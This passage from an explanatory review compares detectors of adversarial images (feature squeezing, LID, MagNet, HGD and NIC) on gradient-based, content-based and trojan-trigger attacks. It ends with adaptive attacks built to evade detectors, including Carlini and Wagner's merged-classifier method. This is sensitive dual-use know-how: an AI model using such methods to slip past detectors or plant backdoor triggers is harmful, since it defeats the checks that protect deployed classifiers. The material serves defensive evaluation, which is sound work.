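2. Make several simplified copies, for example one with fewer shades and one with smoothed pixels.
3. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and F(x). The total lies between 0 and 2.
4. Flag the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the classifier gives a noisy scan a 90% probability of being a 3 and a 10% probability of being a 7, but gives the simplified copy 10% and 90%. Each probability changes by 0.8, so the score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

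Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only unaltered images, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it. But they chose the combination of simplifying steps that did best in tests against eleven attack set-ups, all gradient-based in the NIC paper's sense. The choice of steps therefore depended on how well they detected small changes.

The threshold was 0.0029 for handwritten digits but 1.1402 for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, because simplifying a colour photograph changes the classifier's output much more. If simplification reduced the probability of the wrong class from 99% to 50%, the score would be 0.98, which is high enough to flag a digit but not a photograph.

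### Squeezing by hand

To reduce an image to i bits per colour, the detector multiplies each pixel value by 2^i − 1, rounds to a whole number, and divides by 2^i − 1. With one bit, pixels below 0.5 become black and those above 0.5 become white.

Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of a small window around it. If a single white pixel (1) sits on a black background (0), a 3-by-3 window centred on it contains eight 0s and one 1. The middle value is 0, so the white pixel disappears. In the middle of a white 5-by-5 square, all nine values are 1, so nothing changes. Only the square's four corner pixels disappear, because their windows contain four white pixels and five black ones.

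If a uniform change of brightness adds 0.2 to all nine values, the middle value also rises by 0.2, so the smoothed image is brighter by the same amount.

Applied to a digit with a background of 0 and ink of 1, the two methods give these results:

| Change to the digit | After one-bit colour | After 3-by-3 median smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| One stray white pixel on the background | Remains | Disappears |
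| White 5-by-5 square on the background | Remains | Loses its four corner pixels |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.2, up to white | Disappears | Remains |
| Every pixel brighter by 0.6, up to white | The whole image turns white | Remains |

One-bit colour removes the shift of 0.2 completely. If that shift fooled the classifier, the classifier should label the restored digit correctly, and the change in its answer should set off the detector. The shift of 0.6 lifts the background over the cutoff, so the filter turns the whole image white. The detector may still raise an alarm if the classifier's answer for the blank image differs from its answer for the brightened digit, but only because the filter destroyed the picture.

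Colour photographs need more shades, so this protection largely disappears. The best combination for CIFAR-10 used five bits, which leaves 32 levels per colour. A pixel of 0.39 rounds to 12/31, and so does the same pixel after noise has raised it to 0.40. Brightening it by 0.2 to 0.59 gives 18/31, which is still 0.19 brighter than the rounded original. The brightened picture is therefore almost equally bright before and after rounding, and the classifier will probably make the same mistake on both versions.

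That combination also included non-local smoothing, which averages each small patch of the image with similar patches nearby. This shouldn't undo a change of lighting either, because the similar patches have become brighter too.

A larger smoothing window would erase the digit before it removed the white square. A 5-by-5 window would erase a pen stroke two pixels wide, which fills only 10 of the window's 25 values. Even a 7-by-7 window would leave the square's middle pixel white, since 25 of the window's 49 values are white. The 2-by-2 window in Xu and colleagues' best combinations would enlarge the square from 25 pixels to 32, because it takes the brighter of the two middle values.

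Dirt is easier to detect. A 2-by-2 speck fills at most four of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 window, so median smoothing removes it completely. Such specks resemble the scattered pixels changed by JSMA, and Xu and colleagues found median smoothing particularly effective against attacks of that kind.

Feature squeezing relies on simplification to remove the attacker's change while keeping the content. When the change is itself content, such as a large sticker, the filter can't distinguish it from the content it should keep.

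Among gradient-based attacks, the size of the change can't fully explain which images the detector misses. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 21% of successful FGSM images and 55% of BIM images, compared with at least 98% for the Carlini-Wagner attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM escaped because their changes were larger. That fits FGSM, but they measured smaller average changes for BIM than for the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, in both L2 and L∞.

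### Local intrinsic dimensionality

LID measures how quickly the number of neighbours around an image grows as the search distance increases. If points are spread evenly along a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat sheet, it multiplies the number by four, and in m dimensions by 2^m. The growth rate can therefore be used to estimate how many dimensions the nearby data spreads across.

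Xingjun Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) built a detector from this measure in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. (Xingjun Ma is not the Ma of the NIC paper.) They expected adversarial examples to have high values because ordinary images vary in relatively few ways, while an attacker who can adjust every pixel separately can change an image in ways that ordinary images never vary.

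The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours, in order:

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ].

Take two images with four neighbours each:

| Distances | Logarithms of each distance divided by the largest | Average | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.386, −0.693, −0.288, 0 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | −0.163, −0.105, −0.051, 0 | −0.080 | 12.5 |

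The second image has no close neighbours but several farther away at nearly the same distance, which is typical of high-dimensional data. LID depends only on the ratios between the distances, so distances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would also give 1.7. An image can therefore be far from all others and still have a low LID.

The detector measures distances between the activations inside the classifier, not between pixels. For each image, it draws a random batch of 100 ordinary images, finds the nearest 20 or 30 in every layer, and uses their distances to calculate one LID value per layer. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by this count, so each image produced 26 values. Logistic regression then learns how much weight to give each value.

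This last step needs attack examples. Xingjun Ma and colleagues used a close relative of FGSM, two versions of BIM, JSMA and an optimisation attack of the Carlini-Wagner type, and normally trained a separate detector for each. The harmless examples included ordinary images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack's change. None of the training examples had a lighting change, a patch or a trigger.

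The detector can generalise to some extent. Xingjun Ma and colleagues trained one version only on the FGSM-like attack and tested it on the others. They measured the chance that it scores a random attack image higher than a random harmless one. On CIFAR-10 this was 82% to 93%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 90% on JSMA, which changes few pixels, so the sign the detector uses doesn't depend on a change that covers the whole image. But all of these attacks search for small changes.

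A content change could escape detection in two ways. First, the changed image could still resemble ordinary images. A lighting change has only one adjustable parameter, and photographs already vary in brightness, so a darkened photograph may have much the same neighbours as one taken at dusk. Second, the change could produce an unusual pattern in layers to which the logistic regression gives little weight. In the CIFAR-10 network, LID separated attacks from ordinary images mainly in the later layers, and most clearly in the last.

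The sign also depends on how the attacker made the example. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found LID ineffective on adversarial examples made for a different model. An attacker who finds a bad lighting level on a substitute model may therefore have an extra advantage, though the paper's experiments didn't include lighting.

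But a large content change can also make LID rise. Suppose a sticker moves the first image in the table 3 units away from its neighbours, at right angles to the directions in which they vary. By Pythagoras, its distances to them become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and its LID rises from 1.7 to 4.2. A move of 10 units would raise it to about 26. A detector that uses LID should therefore catch some stickers easily, provided they cause activity unlike that of ordinary images in a layer the detector relies on.

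### MagNet

A denoiser tries to turn an altered image back into an ordinary one. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, used autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. An autoencoder that has learned only from ordinary images should reproduce those well and other images badly. The difference is the reconstruction error:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖,

where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. MagNet flags an image if this error is too large. If none of its detectors flags the image, it passes the rebuilt version to the classifier, in the hope that rebuilding has removed any remaining noise.

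MagNet needs no attack examples. Meng and Chen trained separate autoencoders on 55,000 digits and 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, then used another 5,000 images from each dataset to set the detection thresholds. For digits, they chose thresholds that let each detector flag at most 0.1% of these images. For the photographs, they also added faint random noise during training, so those autoencoders learned to remove it.

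MagNet should often detect a content change more easily than faint noise. If an autoencoder restored the scanned 7 perfectly, the reconstruction error would equal the L2 size of the change, which was 4.0 for the white square and 0.28 for the faint noise. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that reconstruction error alone works only when the change is large.

But the autoencoder may reproduce the sticker as well. *Security Matters* (2018) points out that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that an input is close to the legitimate images. MagNet's autoencoder for photographs has just three layers of 3-by-3 filters, so each output pixel depends only on a 7-by-7 area of the input. Such a network can learn what small areas usually look like, but it can't distinguish a patch of plain colour that belongs on a car from one that covers part of it. It could probably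 copy a patch with ordinary colours and textures quite well.

The same goes for brightness, because a photograph that is 0.2 brighter still consists of ordinary-looking small areas. But nearly all the training digits have black backgrounds, so the autoencoder may rebuild a digit's grey background badly enough for the detector to flag the image.

For photographs, MagNet has a second type of detector that compares the classifier's answer for the original image, F(x), with its answer for the rebuilt image, F(ae(x)). It can detect a small change in the image that greatly changes the answer. This is close to feature squeezing, but with a trained filter instead of a fixed one, and it has the same weakness if the filter leaves the sticker in place.

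### HGD

HGD, the high-level representation guided denoiser, corrects images instead of flagging them, but a developer can use it for detection by comparing the classifier's answers before and after the correction. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, designed it for large photographs after an ordinary denoiser had failed. In one test, the ordinary denoiser reduced the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy stayed at about 14%. The remaining noise grew from layer to layer in the classifier until it was almost as disruptive as before. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) calls this the error amplification effect.

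Liao and colleagues therefore stopped judging the denoiser by its pixels. They trained it to reduce

‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖,

where x is the original image, x̂ is the denoised one, and f_l is the output of a late layer of the classifier. With a version that used the logits, accuracy in the same test rose to 69%. The corrected images actually contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. HGD had learned to add changes that counteract the attack, as well as to remove some of the attacker's noise.

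Liao and colleagues acknowledge that HGD's ability depends on how representative its training set is. They made seven altered versions of each of 30,000 photographs, using FGSM and its iterative form, with L∞ limits between 1 and 16 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. A lighting change of 0.2 is 51 on that scale, more than three times the largest change in the training set, and it has none of the fine pattern that HGD learned to counteract. Correcting an image with a sticker would also mean inventing whatever the sticker covers.

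A denoiser can also damage images that differ from its training data. Ma and colleagues found that denoisers often removed parts of the real objects from images with altered lighting, and suggested that the colours of those parts were rare in the training data. The classifier's answer could then change for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### When the detector consults a trojaned model

Feature squeezing, MagNet's second detector and HGD all rely on the classifier's output for a filtered image. If the classifier is sound, removing the attacker's change should restore the correct output. Xu and colleagues state this condition explicitly, assuming an attacker who can read the model but cannot influence it. The condition fails against a trojaning attacker, who has already altered the model.

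Suppose a trojaned classifier labels a 7 with a white square in the corner as a 3, with 99% probability. Median smoothing trims the corners of the square, but the rest still triggers the backdoor, so the classifier labels the smoothed copy as a 3 with 97% probability. The two predictions agree because the trigger caused both. After inspecting images with triggers that feature squeezing missed, Ma and colleagues gave this explanation, writing that squeezing had left the trigger's effects "degraded but not eliminated".

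The retraining helps the trigger work even after squeezing. If squeezing reduced the chosen neuron's value from 10 to 6 in Liu and colleagues' illustration, that would still be 60 times its value on an ordinary image. An adversarial patch on a clean model can also work after squeezing, especially if its designer trained it to work at many sizes and angles, but the trojaning attacker can adjust the model's response as well as the pattern.

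The detector can raise an alarm even when squeezing doesn't change the label. The drop from 99% to 97% gives a score of 0.04, which is far below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 but well above the 0.0029 that Xu and colleagues used for digits. With a threshold that low, the trigger has to survive squeezing almost undamaged to avoid detection. A faint trigger that only just works may fail after squeezing, which would restore the right label and reveal the attack.

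LID depends on the tampered model in another way, because it measures distances between that model's activations. A stamped 7 that the model confidently labels as a 3 can look just like an ordinary 3 in the last layer, but it may stand out clearly in the layer with the trigger neuron. The trigger gives that neuron an unusually large value, and a large move in a direction that ordinary images don't use tends to increase LID. Whether the detector catches the image therefore depends on how much weight it gives that layer.

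MagNet's reconstruction error has an advantage here because it doesn't involve the classifier, so the attacker can't make a stamp easier to rebuild by changing the classifier's weights. Poisoned training data could remove this advantage, because an autoencoder trained on the same data that planted the backdoor may learn to reproduce the stamp as part of an ordinary image. Xingjun Ma and colleagues assume that the initial training data contains no adversarial examples.

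### What the mechanisms predict

These predictions follow from how the detectors work, not from measured detection rates. For HGD, "miss" means the classifier gives the same wrong answer before and after the correction.

| Change | Feature squeezing | LID | MagNet's reconstruction error | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Miss on colour photographs; catch small shifts on black-and-white digits, with large shifts uncertain | Miss if the image stays among ordinary ones | Miss on photographs; catch on digits if the background turns grey | Miss, unless it damages the object |
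| Rectangle patch | Miss if the patch is much larger than the smoothing window | Catch if the patch causes unusual activity in a layer that counts | Miss if the autoencoder can copy the patch | Miss |
| Dirt | Catch small specks; miss large ones | Uncertain, though success on JSMA is encouraging | Catch if the autoencoder rebuilds the specks badly | Miss specks that it can't remove |
| Trojan trigger | Miss if the trigger survives almost intact; more likely to catch it where the threshold is very low | Catch if the trigger neuron's layer counts; miss if only the last layer does | Catch if the autoencoder rebuilds the stamp badly and its training data was clean | Miss if the trigger survives |

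## How much did detectors catch when both kinds of attack were tried?

In a 2019 paper, Ma and colleagues compared their detector, NIC (Neural-network Invariant Checking), with feature squeezing, LID, MagNet and HGD on gradient-based and content-based attacks. NIC caught every content-based image in the comparison. Among the older detectors, only feature squeezing did much worse on content-based attacks than on gradient-based ones.

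### How NIC checks a single layer

In programming, an invariant is a condition that always holds when a program works correctly. For example, a function that computes Fibonacci numbers can check that its input isn't negative. Nobody can write out such conditions for a neural network by hand, so NIC learns approximate ones from harmless images. Unlike LID and HGD, it doesn't need attack images for training.

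A value invariant describes the normal activity of one layer. In their slides, Ma and colleagues illustrate it with a layer of four neurons. An ordinary scan of a 1 produces the values 20, 30, 0 and 0, while an altered scan produces 10 in all four neurons. None of the altered values is extreme, but the pattern is wrong because an ordinary 1 activates only the first two neurons.

NIC learns a layer's normal patterns by recording the layer's activations on the harmless training images and fitting a one-class support vector machine (SVM) to them. A one-class SVM is a classifier that learns from examples of a single class by drawing a boundary around them. The standard version only outputs whether a new example falls inside the boundary. Ma and colleagues changed it to return a score for how well the example fits.

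### How NIC checks the step between layers

An attack can leave every layer looking normal and still produce a combination that ordinary images don't. The slides give an example with two layers of four neurons:

| Image | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 1 | 20, 30, 0, 0 | 40, 20, 0, 0 |
| Ordinary 0 | 0, 30, 40, 0 | 30, 60, 50, 0 |
| Attack image | 22, 34, 0, 0 | 28, 54, 46, 0 |

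The attack image resembles a 1 in the first layer and a 0 in the second. It would pass a value check on each layer, but no ordinary image changes from a 1 to a 0 between layers. A provenance invariant describes which patterns in one layer normally lead to which patterns in the next.

Learning these pairs directly from the neurons would be difficult. One network that Ma and colleagues tested has a layer of 802,816 neurons, so a pair of layers that size would involve 1.6 million numbers. NIC instead summarizes each layer's activations as a set of class probabilities. It copies the network up to that layer, freezes the copied weights, and trains a new softmax layer on top to predict the image's class. For a digit classifier, each layer then yields ten probabilities and each pair of layers yields twenty. Another one-class SVM learns which pairs of predictions are normal.

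Ma and colleagues explain the idea with a network that recognises birds, bats and dogs. An early layer might respond to beaks, wings, teeth, feathers and fur, and the next layer to broader features such as having two wings or four legs. Birds and bats both have two wings, so an image that looks like a bat in the early layer could reasonably look like a bird in the next, but a change from dog to bird would be much more suspicious.

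A network with five hidden layers needs five value checks and four provenance checks. A final one-class SVM combines the nine scores. The NIC paper leaves out the details of this step, but *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) describes it as flagging any image whose final score falls below a threshold.

The checks reuse activations that the classifier has already computed, which limits the extra running time. The increase was 3% to 9% for the digit and CIFAR-10 networks and 18% to 28% for the ImageNet networks.

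### The stamped faces

Ma and colleagues show the provenance check at work on the trojaned face-recognition network, which identifies anyone with the stamp as A.J. Buckley. They stamped photographs of three other people and looked at the predictions from layers 17 and 18:

| Person in the photograph | Layer 17's probability for the right person | Layer 18's probability for Buckley |
|---|---|---|
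| Mark Pellegrino | 87% | 93% |
| Steven Weber | 72% | 97% |
| Carmine Giovinazzo | 92% | 97% |

Both layers would typically assign Pellegrino a probability of about 90% in an ordinary photograph of him. In the stamped photograph, his probability falls from 87% to 0.01% within a single layer.

The trojaning attack is likely to cause a sudden change like this because its retraining leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The stamped photographs also produced unusual values in layer 18, but the provenance violation was larger. Neither check can show that the network has a backdoor, because ordinary adversarial examples can cause similar violations in a clean network.

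### How the researchers ran the comparison

Ma and colleagues used thirteen general image classifiers: six for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. They also used the face-recognition network for the trojaning attack. They split each dataset into 60% for training the detector, 20% for tuning it and 20% for testing. They made 100 images for each attack on each model.

The gradient-based attacks used the settings that Xu and colleagues used for feature squeezing. Each targeted attack had two versions. One aimed for the next class in the list, such as a 3 for an image of a 2, and the other aimed for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability.

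The content-based attacks were tested less broadly. The lighting, rectangle and dirt images came from Pei and colleagues, who had generated and published them with DeepXplore for three digit networks and three ImageNet networks. Ma and colleagues tried the trojaning attack on two digit networks and the face network. They tried no content-based attack on CIFAR-10.

Each test used 100 images, so small differences mean little. Even a detector that catches all 100 could miss up to about 3% of such images in the long run.

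### Results for content-based attacks

The table gives detection rates as percentages. The denoiser is MagNet for digits and HGD for ImageNet and faces. Where an entry is a range, it covers two digit networks.

| Attack | Images | NIC | Denoiser | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Digits | 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 39–41 |
| Lighting | ImageNet | 100 | 69 | 89 | 40 |
| Rectangle patch | Digits | 100 | 100 | 99–100 | 71–72 |
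| Rectangle patch | ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 91 | 82 |
| Dirt | Digits | 100 | 100 | 99–100 | 96–97 |
| Dirt | ImageNet | 100 | 88 | 83 | 89 |
| Trojaning | Digits | 100 | 99–100 | 97–100 | 78–82 |
| Trojaning | Faces | 100 | 80 | 75 | 67 |

Feature squeezing caught most of the dirt and missed most of the lighting changes, roughly as its design suggests. It also caught at least two thirds of the rectangles and at least two thirds of the triggers, which is more than its mechanism alone would suggest. Squeezing evidently weakened many of these patches enough to change the classifier's output.

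The low detection rate for lighting attacks on digits is more surprising, because one-bit colour should undo small shifts in brightness. The shifts may have been large, but the paper doesn't report their size.

HGD caught all of the rectangles on ImageNet, although its design suggests it would not. The denoiser may have distorted the rectangle or the object enough to change the classifier's output, even without reconstructing what was underneath. For stamped images, Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that denoisers redraw the trigger in a form less likely to activate the backdoor.

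LID caught nearly everything on digits but only 75% of the stamped faces. Ma and colleagues attribute its weaker ImageNet results to the variety of the photographs, which puts ordinary images far from their neighbours and makes attack images stand out less. They don't say which attack images they used to train LID. If they trained and tested it on the same kind of attack, such as lighting changes, its detection rate would not show how well it handles an unfamiliar one.

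### Results for gradient-based attacks

Each range covers the two target classes. Ma and colleagues left out JSMA on ImageNet because it needs too much computation. Feature squeezing has no result for digits attacked with DeepFool.

| Attack | Images | NIC | Denoiser | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Digits | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 21 |
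| FGSM | ImageNet | 100 | 97 | 82 | 43 |
| BIM | Digits | 100 | 100 | 96 | 98 |
| BIM | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 55 |
| BIM | ImageNet | 100 | 95 | 78 | 64 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | Digits | 100 | 96–97 | 92–93 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85–87 | 91 | 98–100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | ImageNet | 99–100 | 92 | 85–86 | 98–100 |
| DeepFool | Digits | 100 | 91 | 92 | – |
| DeepFool | CIFAR-10 | 91 | 87 | 84 | 77 |
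| DeepFool | ImageNet | 90 | 83 | 83 | 79 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | Digits | 100 | 85–87 | 91–92 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | CIFAR-10 | 96–100 | 89–91 | 86–88 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | ImageNet | 96–100 | 83–85 | 78–80 | 92–100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | Digits | 100 | 85 | 92 | 91–94 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | CIFAR-10 | 98–100 | 74–76 | 90–91 | 98–100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | ImageNet | 100 | 81–82 | 79–80 | 98–100 |
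| JSMA | Digits | 100 | 84 | 96 | 100 |
| JSMA | CIFAR-10 | 94–100 | 72–74 | 92 | 84–89 |

Across both tables, feature squeezing did worst against FGSM on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it did almost equally badly against FGSM (43%) and lighting (40%). Ma and colleagues describe lighting as similar to FGSM but with larger pixel changes that squeezing can hardly undo.

NIC's weakest results were also on a gradient-based attack. It caught 90% of the DeepFool images in the ImageNet comparison and 89% in a separate test on VGG19, slightly below the "over 90%" in the paper's abstract. Ma and colleagues suggest that DeepFool is harder to detect because it makes smaller changes than the targeted attacks do.

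### Was there a gap between the two classes?

Averaging the rates in the comparison, with each network and target class counted separately, shows how little the class of attack explains:

| Images and attack class | NIC | Denoiser | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient-based | 100 | 90 | 94 | 98 |
| Digits, content-based | 100 | 100 | 99 | 72 |
| ImageNet, gradient-based | 98 | 88 | 81 | 86 |
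| ImageNet, content-based | 100 | 86 | 88 | 70 |

Feature squeezing did worse on content-based attacks than on gradient-based ones, by 26 points on digits and 16 on ImageNet. LID did better on content-based attacks in both cases, and MagNet did better on them on digits. HGD's two averages are close, although the content-based one combines 69% on lighting with 100% on rectangles. Ma and colleagues concluded that the older detectors each work well on some attacks and poorly on others. The figures support that conclusion, but not a general rule that detectors miss content-based attacks.

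These averages also combine results from different networks. On digits, most of the content-based tests used LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, while the gradient-based tests used a network by Carlini and Wagner. On ImageNet, the content-based tests used VGG19 and the gradient-based tests used Inception v3. Part of any difference between the two kinds of attack could therefore come from the networks.

Ma and colleagues probably copied feature squeezing's results on gradient-based attacks from a paper that Xu and colleagues had published two years earlier. All of those results, and the false positive rates, match after rounding. But Xu and colleagues used a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet for ImageNet, which are not the networks that Ma and colleagues name for this comparison. If they did copy the figures, feature squeezing's 21% and NIC's 100% for FGSM on CIFAR-10 come from attacks on different networks.

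The 21% also comes from a small sample. Xu and colleagues' FGSM detection rates on CIFAR-10 are all multiples of 1/48, so the detector probably caught ten of 48 images. The true rate could easily be 15% or 30%, but either would still be far below the detector's rates for most other attacks.

### What each of NIC's checks contributed

Ma and colleagues also tested each kind of invariant alone. These are some of the results, again as percentages:

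| Attack | Images | Value checks alone | Provenance checks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ImageNet | 99 | 30 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0, least-likely class | ImageNet | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Lighting | ImageNet | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Dirt | ImageNet | 43 | 97 | 100 |
| Trojaning | Faces | 46 | 100 | 100 |

FGSM changes many pixels slightly and mainly disturbs the first few layers. Their features are too simple to predict the class well, so comparing predictions between them reveals little. The L0 attack changes few pixels, and too few neurons look unusual for the value checks to react strongly. But those neurons activate the wrong neurons in later layers, which the provenance checks can detect.

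NIC's provenance checks alone caught at least 95% of the images in every content-based test. Its value checks mattered mainly for some of the gradient-based attacks, which add faint noise to an image.

### False alarms and harmless changes

NIC's false positive rate was below 4.3% on digits, CIFAR-10 and faces but much higher on ImageNet. The paper's introduction gives an ImageNet rate below 15%, but its detailed results reach 15.2% for VGG19 and 15.9% for VGG16. In the earlier example with 100 attacks among 100,000 images, a rate of 15.9% would produce nearly 15,900 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real even if NIC caught every attack.

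The comparison table makes NIC's false alarms look rarer than the other results do:

| Network | NIC's false positive rate in the comparison | Its rate in the paper's other results |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19, ImageNet | 2.5% | 9.9% with the gradient-based attacks, 15.2% with the content-based ones |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 7.2% | 13.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's network, CIFAR-10 | 3.8% | 4.2% |

The paper doesn't explain the differences. The 7.2% and 3.8% are the rates given elsewhere for other networks, MobileNets and DenseNet, which each appear last in their group. That suggests a copying mistake.

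The difference matters most for VGG19, the network used to compare the detectors on lighting, rectangles and dirt. The comparison lists false positive rates of 3.9% for feature squeezing, 6.2% for HGD and 9.6% for LID. If NIC's rate was 2.5%, it had the fewest false alarms as well as the highest detection rate. If its rate was 15.2%, it had the most false alarms, and the other detectors might have caught more attacks with thresholds that allowed as many false alarms.

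The tests also don't show how NIC handles harmless changes of content. Ma and colleagues measured false positives on ordinary images from each dataset, but they don't report a rate for unusually dark or dirty photographs that the classifier still gets right. NIC looks for unusual activity, which isn't always a sign of an error. A car's camera will often record dusk and mud, so a detector that flags every dark or dirty picture could catch all the attacks in these tests and still be of little use.

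Some of the content-based images may have been easier to detect than those a real attacker would choose. Ma and colleagues suggest that DeepXplore's images often violate NIC's invariants because the tool targets inactive neurons. An attacker who only adjusts the brightness until the classifier fails has no reason to activate unusual neurons. The trojaned digit networks that Ma and colleagues tested were only 93% and about 95% accurate on normal images, whereas Xu and colleagues reported 99.43% for a clean network by Carlini. A backdoor that barely affects ordinary accuracy might disturb the network less and be harder to detect.

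### How much depends on the one-class classifier

NIC works well only with a suitable one-class classifier. Ma and colleagues tried four on a digit network, with these detection rates for six of the attacks:

| Classifier | FGSM | DeepFool | Trojaning | Dirt | Lighting | Rectangle patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest neighbours | 14 | 4 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| SVM with a linear kernel | 22 | 8 | 32 | 34 | 93 | 45 |
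| SVM with a polynomial kernel | 89 | 85 | 94 | 89 | 99 | 95 |
| SVM with an RBF kernel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The first classifier judges an image by its five closest examples. The others are one-class SVMs whose kernel determines what shapes the boundary can take. A linear kernel allows only a flat boundary, while the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which NIC uses, can fit curved boundaries around separate clusters. Ma and colleagues chose it because they expected harmless activity to form small clusters in a mostly empty space.

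The flat boundary caught 93% of the lighting changes but no more than 45% of any other attack. A change in brightness probably moves many activations in a similar direction, so a simple cut-off may be enough to detect it.

The nearest-neighbour result of 2% is odd, because LID also uses distances to neighbours and caught at least 98% of lighting changes on digits. The threshold may have been so strict that the detector flagged almost nothing, harmless or not. The paper gives no false positive rates for the four classifiers, so we can't check this.

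Tuning the SVM seems to matter even with the RBF kernel. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), an independent comparison that didn't optimise the SVM settings, measured an average detection rate of 78.65% for NIC against gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10.

### An attack designed to evade NIC

Ma and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the classifier, the training data and every part of NIC. None of the tests described so far used one.

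To make NIC less predictable, the researchers first trained three versions of the detector, each altering the activations differently before checking them, for example by random scaling and rounding. They then combined the three results for each image by voting. Rounding also masks the gradient, so the attacker has to search at random for an image that evades the detector before improving it by gradient descent.

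The attack extends the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. It looks for an image that the classifier gets wrong while keeping three things close to the original:

- the pixels;
- the activations in every hidden layer;
- the predictions that NIC derives from those layers.

The second and third conditions are meant to satisfy the value and provenance checks. A constant sets the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the system. When Ma and colleagues limited this constant to the LID paper's range of 0.001 to one million, the attack failed on every image. Without the limit, it succeeded on 97% of images from both the digit dataset and CIFAR-10.

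Its average L2 change was 3.98 on digits and 2.76 on CIFAR-10. The change to the digits is about the size of the white 5-by-5 square on the scan of the 7. The CIFAR-10 change equals brightening every colour value in a photograph by 0.05 on the scale from 0 to 1, though the attack spreads its change less evenly. Ma and colleagues show that many of the digits altered to evade even one version of NIC are unrecognisable. Those images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, so the attacker's real success rate is lower than 97%. The paper doesn't report how many remained readable.

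The attack was also slow. On a desktop computer, making an image took about one second without a detector, 420 seconds against one version of NIC and 1,200 seconds against three. The delay would hinder an attacker who needs thousands of images, but 20 minutes is short enough for someone who needs only one to unlock a phone.

Ma and colleagues argue that NIC is harder to evade than feature squeezing because the attack on digits had to make larger changes, averaging 3.98 against NIC and 2.80 against feature squeezing. But Xu and colleagues report that the attack averaging 2.80 succeeded on only 68% of images, so feature squeezing stopped more attempts than NIC did. Feature squeezing was also tested without randomisation, whereas NIC was tested with it. When Xu and colleagues randomised the squeezing and the attacker prepared for it, the average change rose to 3.63 and the success rate fell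 to about 47%. Compared with randomised feature squeezing, NIC required changes only about 10% larger and stopped far fewer attacks.

In their slides, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that NIC is "still vulnerable to such adaptive attacks", but they didn't try a content-based attack designed to evade it. An attacker could search for a brightness that fools the classifier without violating NIC's invariants. Someone planting a backdoor could retrain more of the network so that the prediction shifts gradually from the real person to Buckley, instead of switching all at once between layers 17 and 18.

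## Do detectors hold up against attackers who adapt and against wider sets of attacks?

A detector that does well in tests can still fail in two ways. The attack may be of a kind its designers never considered, such as a sticker in a photograph when the detector was trained on faint noise. Or an attacker may adapt a kind of attack the detector normally catches, searching for an image that fools the classifier without raising an alarm. The evidence on adaptive attacks is much stronger, but most of it concerns small changes to the image.

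### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven recent papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know there is a detector. The second knows how the developer trained it but doesn't have the finished detector or the exact training data. The third knows everything, including the detector's weights.

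Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. The best-informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded the detectors looked identical to the originals.

One of the ten was a separate neural network, by Gong and colleagues, that had learned to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones. To evade it, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with one extra class, "attack". For a digit classifier with ten classes, the score of the eleventh is

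G₁₁(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max Z(x),

where max Z(x) is the classifier's highest logit and D(x) is the detector's own logit, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 6, for a 3, and D(x) is 0.5. The "attack" class then scores 9 and wins. If the attacker adjusts the image until D(x) is −0.1, "attack" scores only 5.4, so the merged classifier answers 3 and the detector stays silent. The attacker can therefore run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on the merged classifier with 3 as the target. On handwritten digits this succeeded every time.

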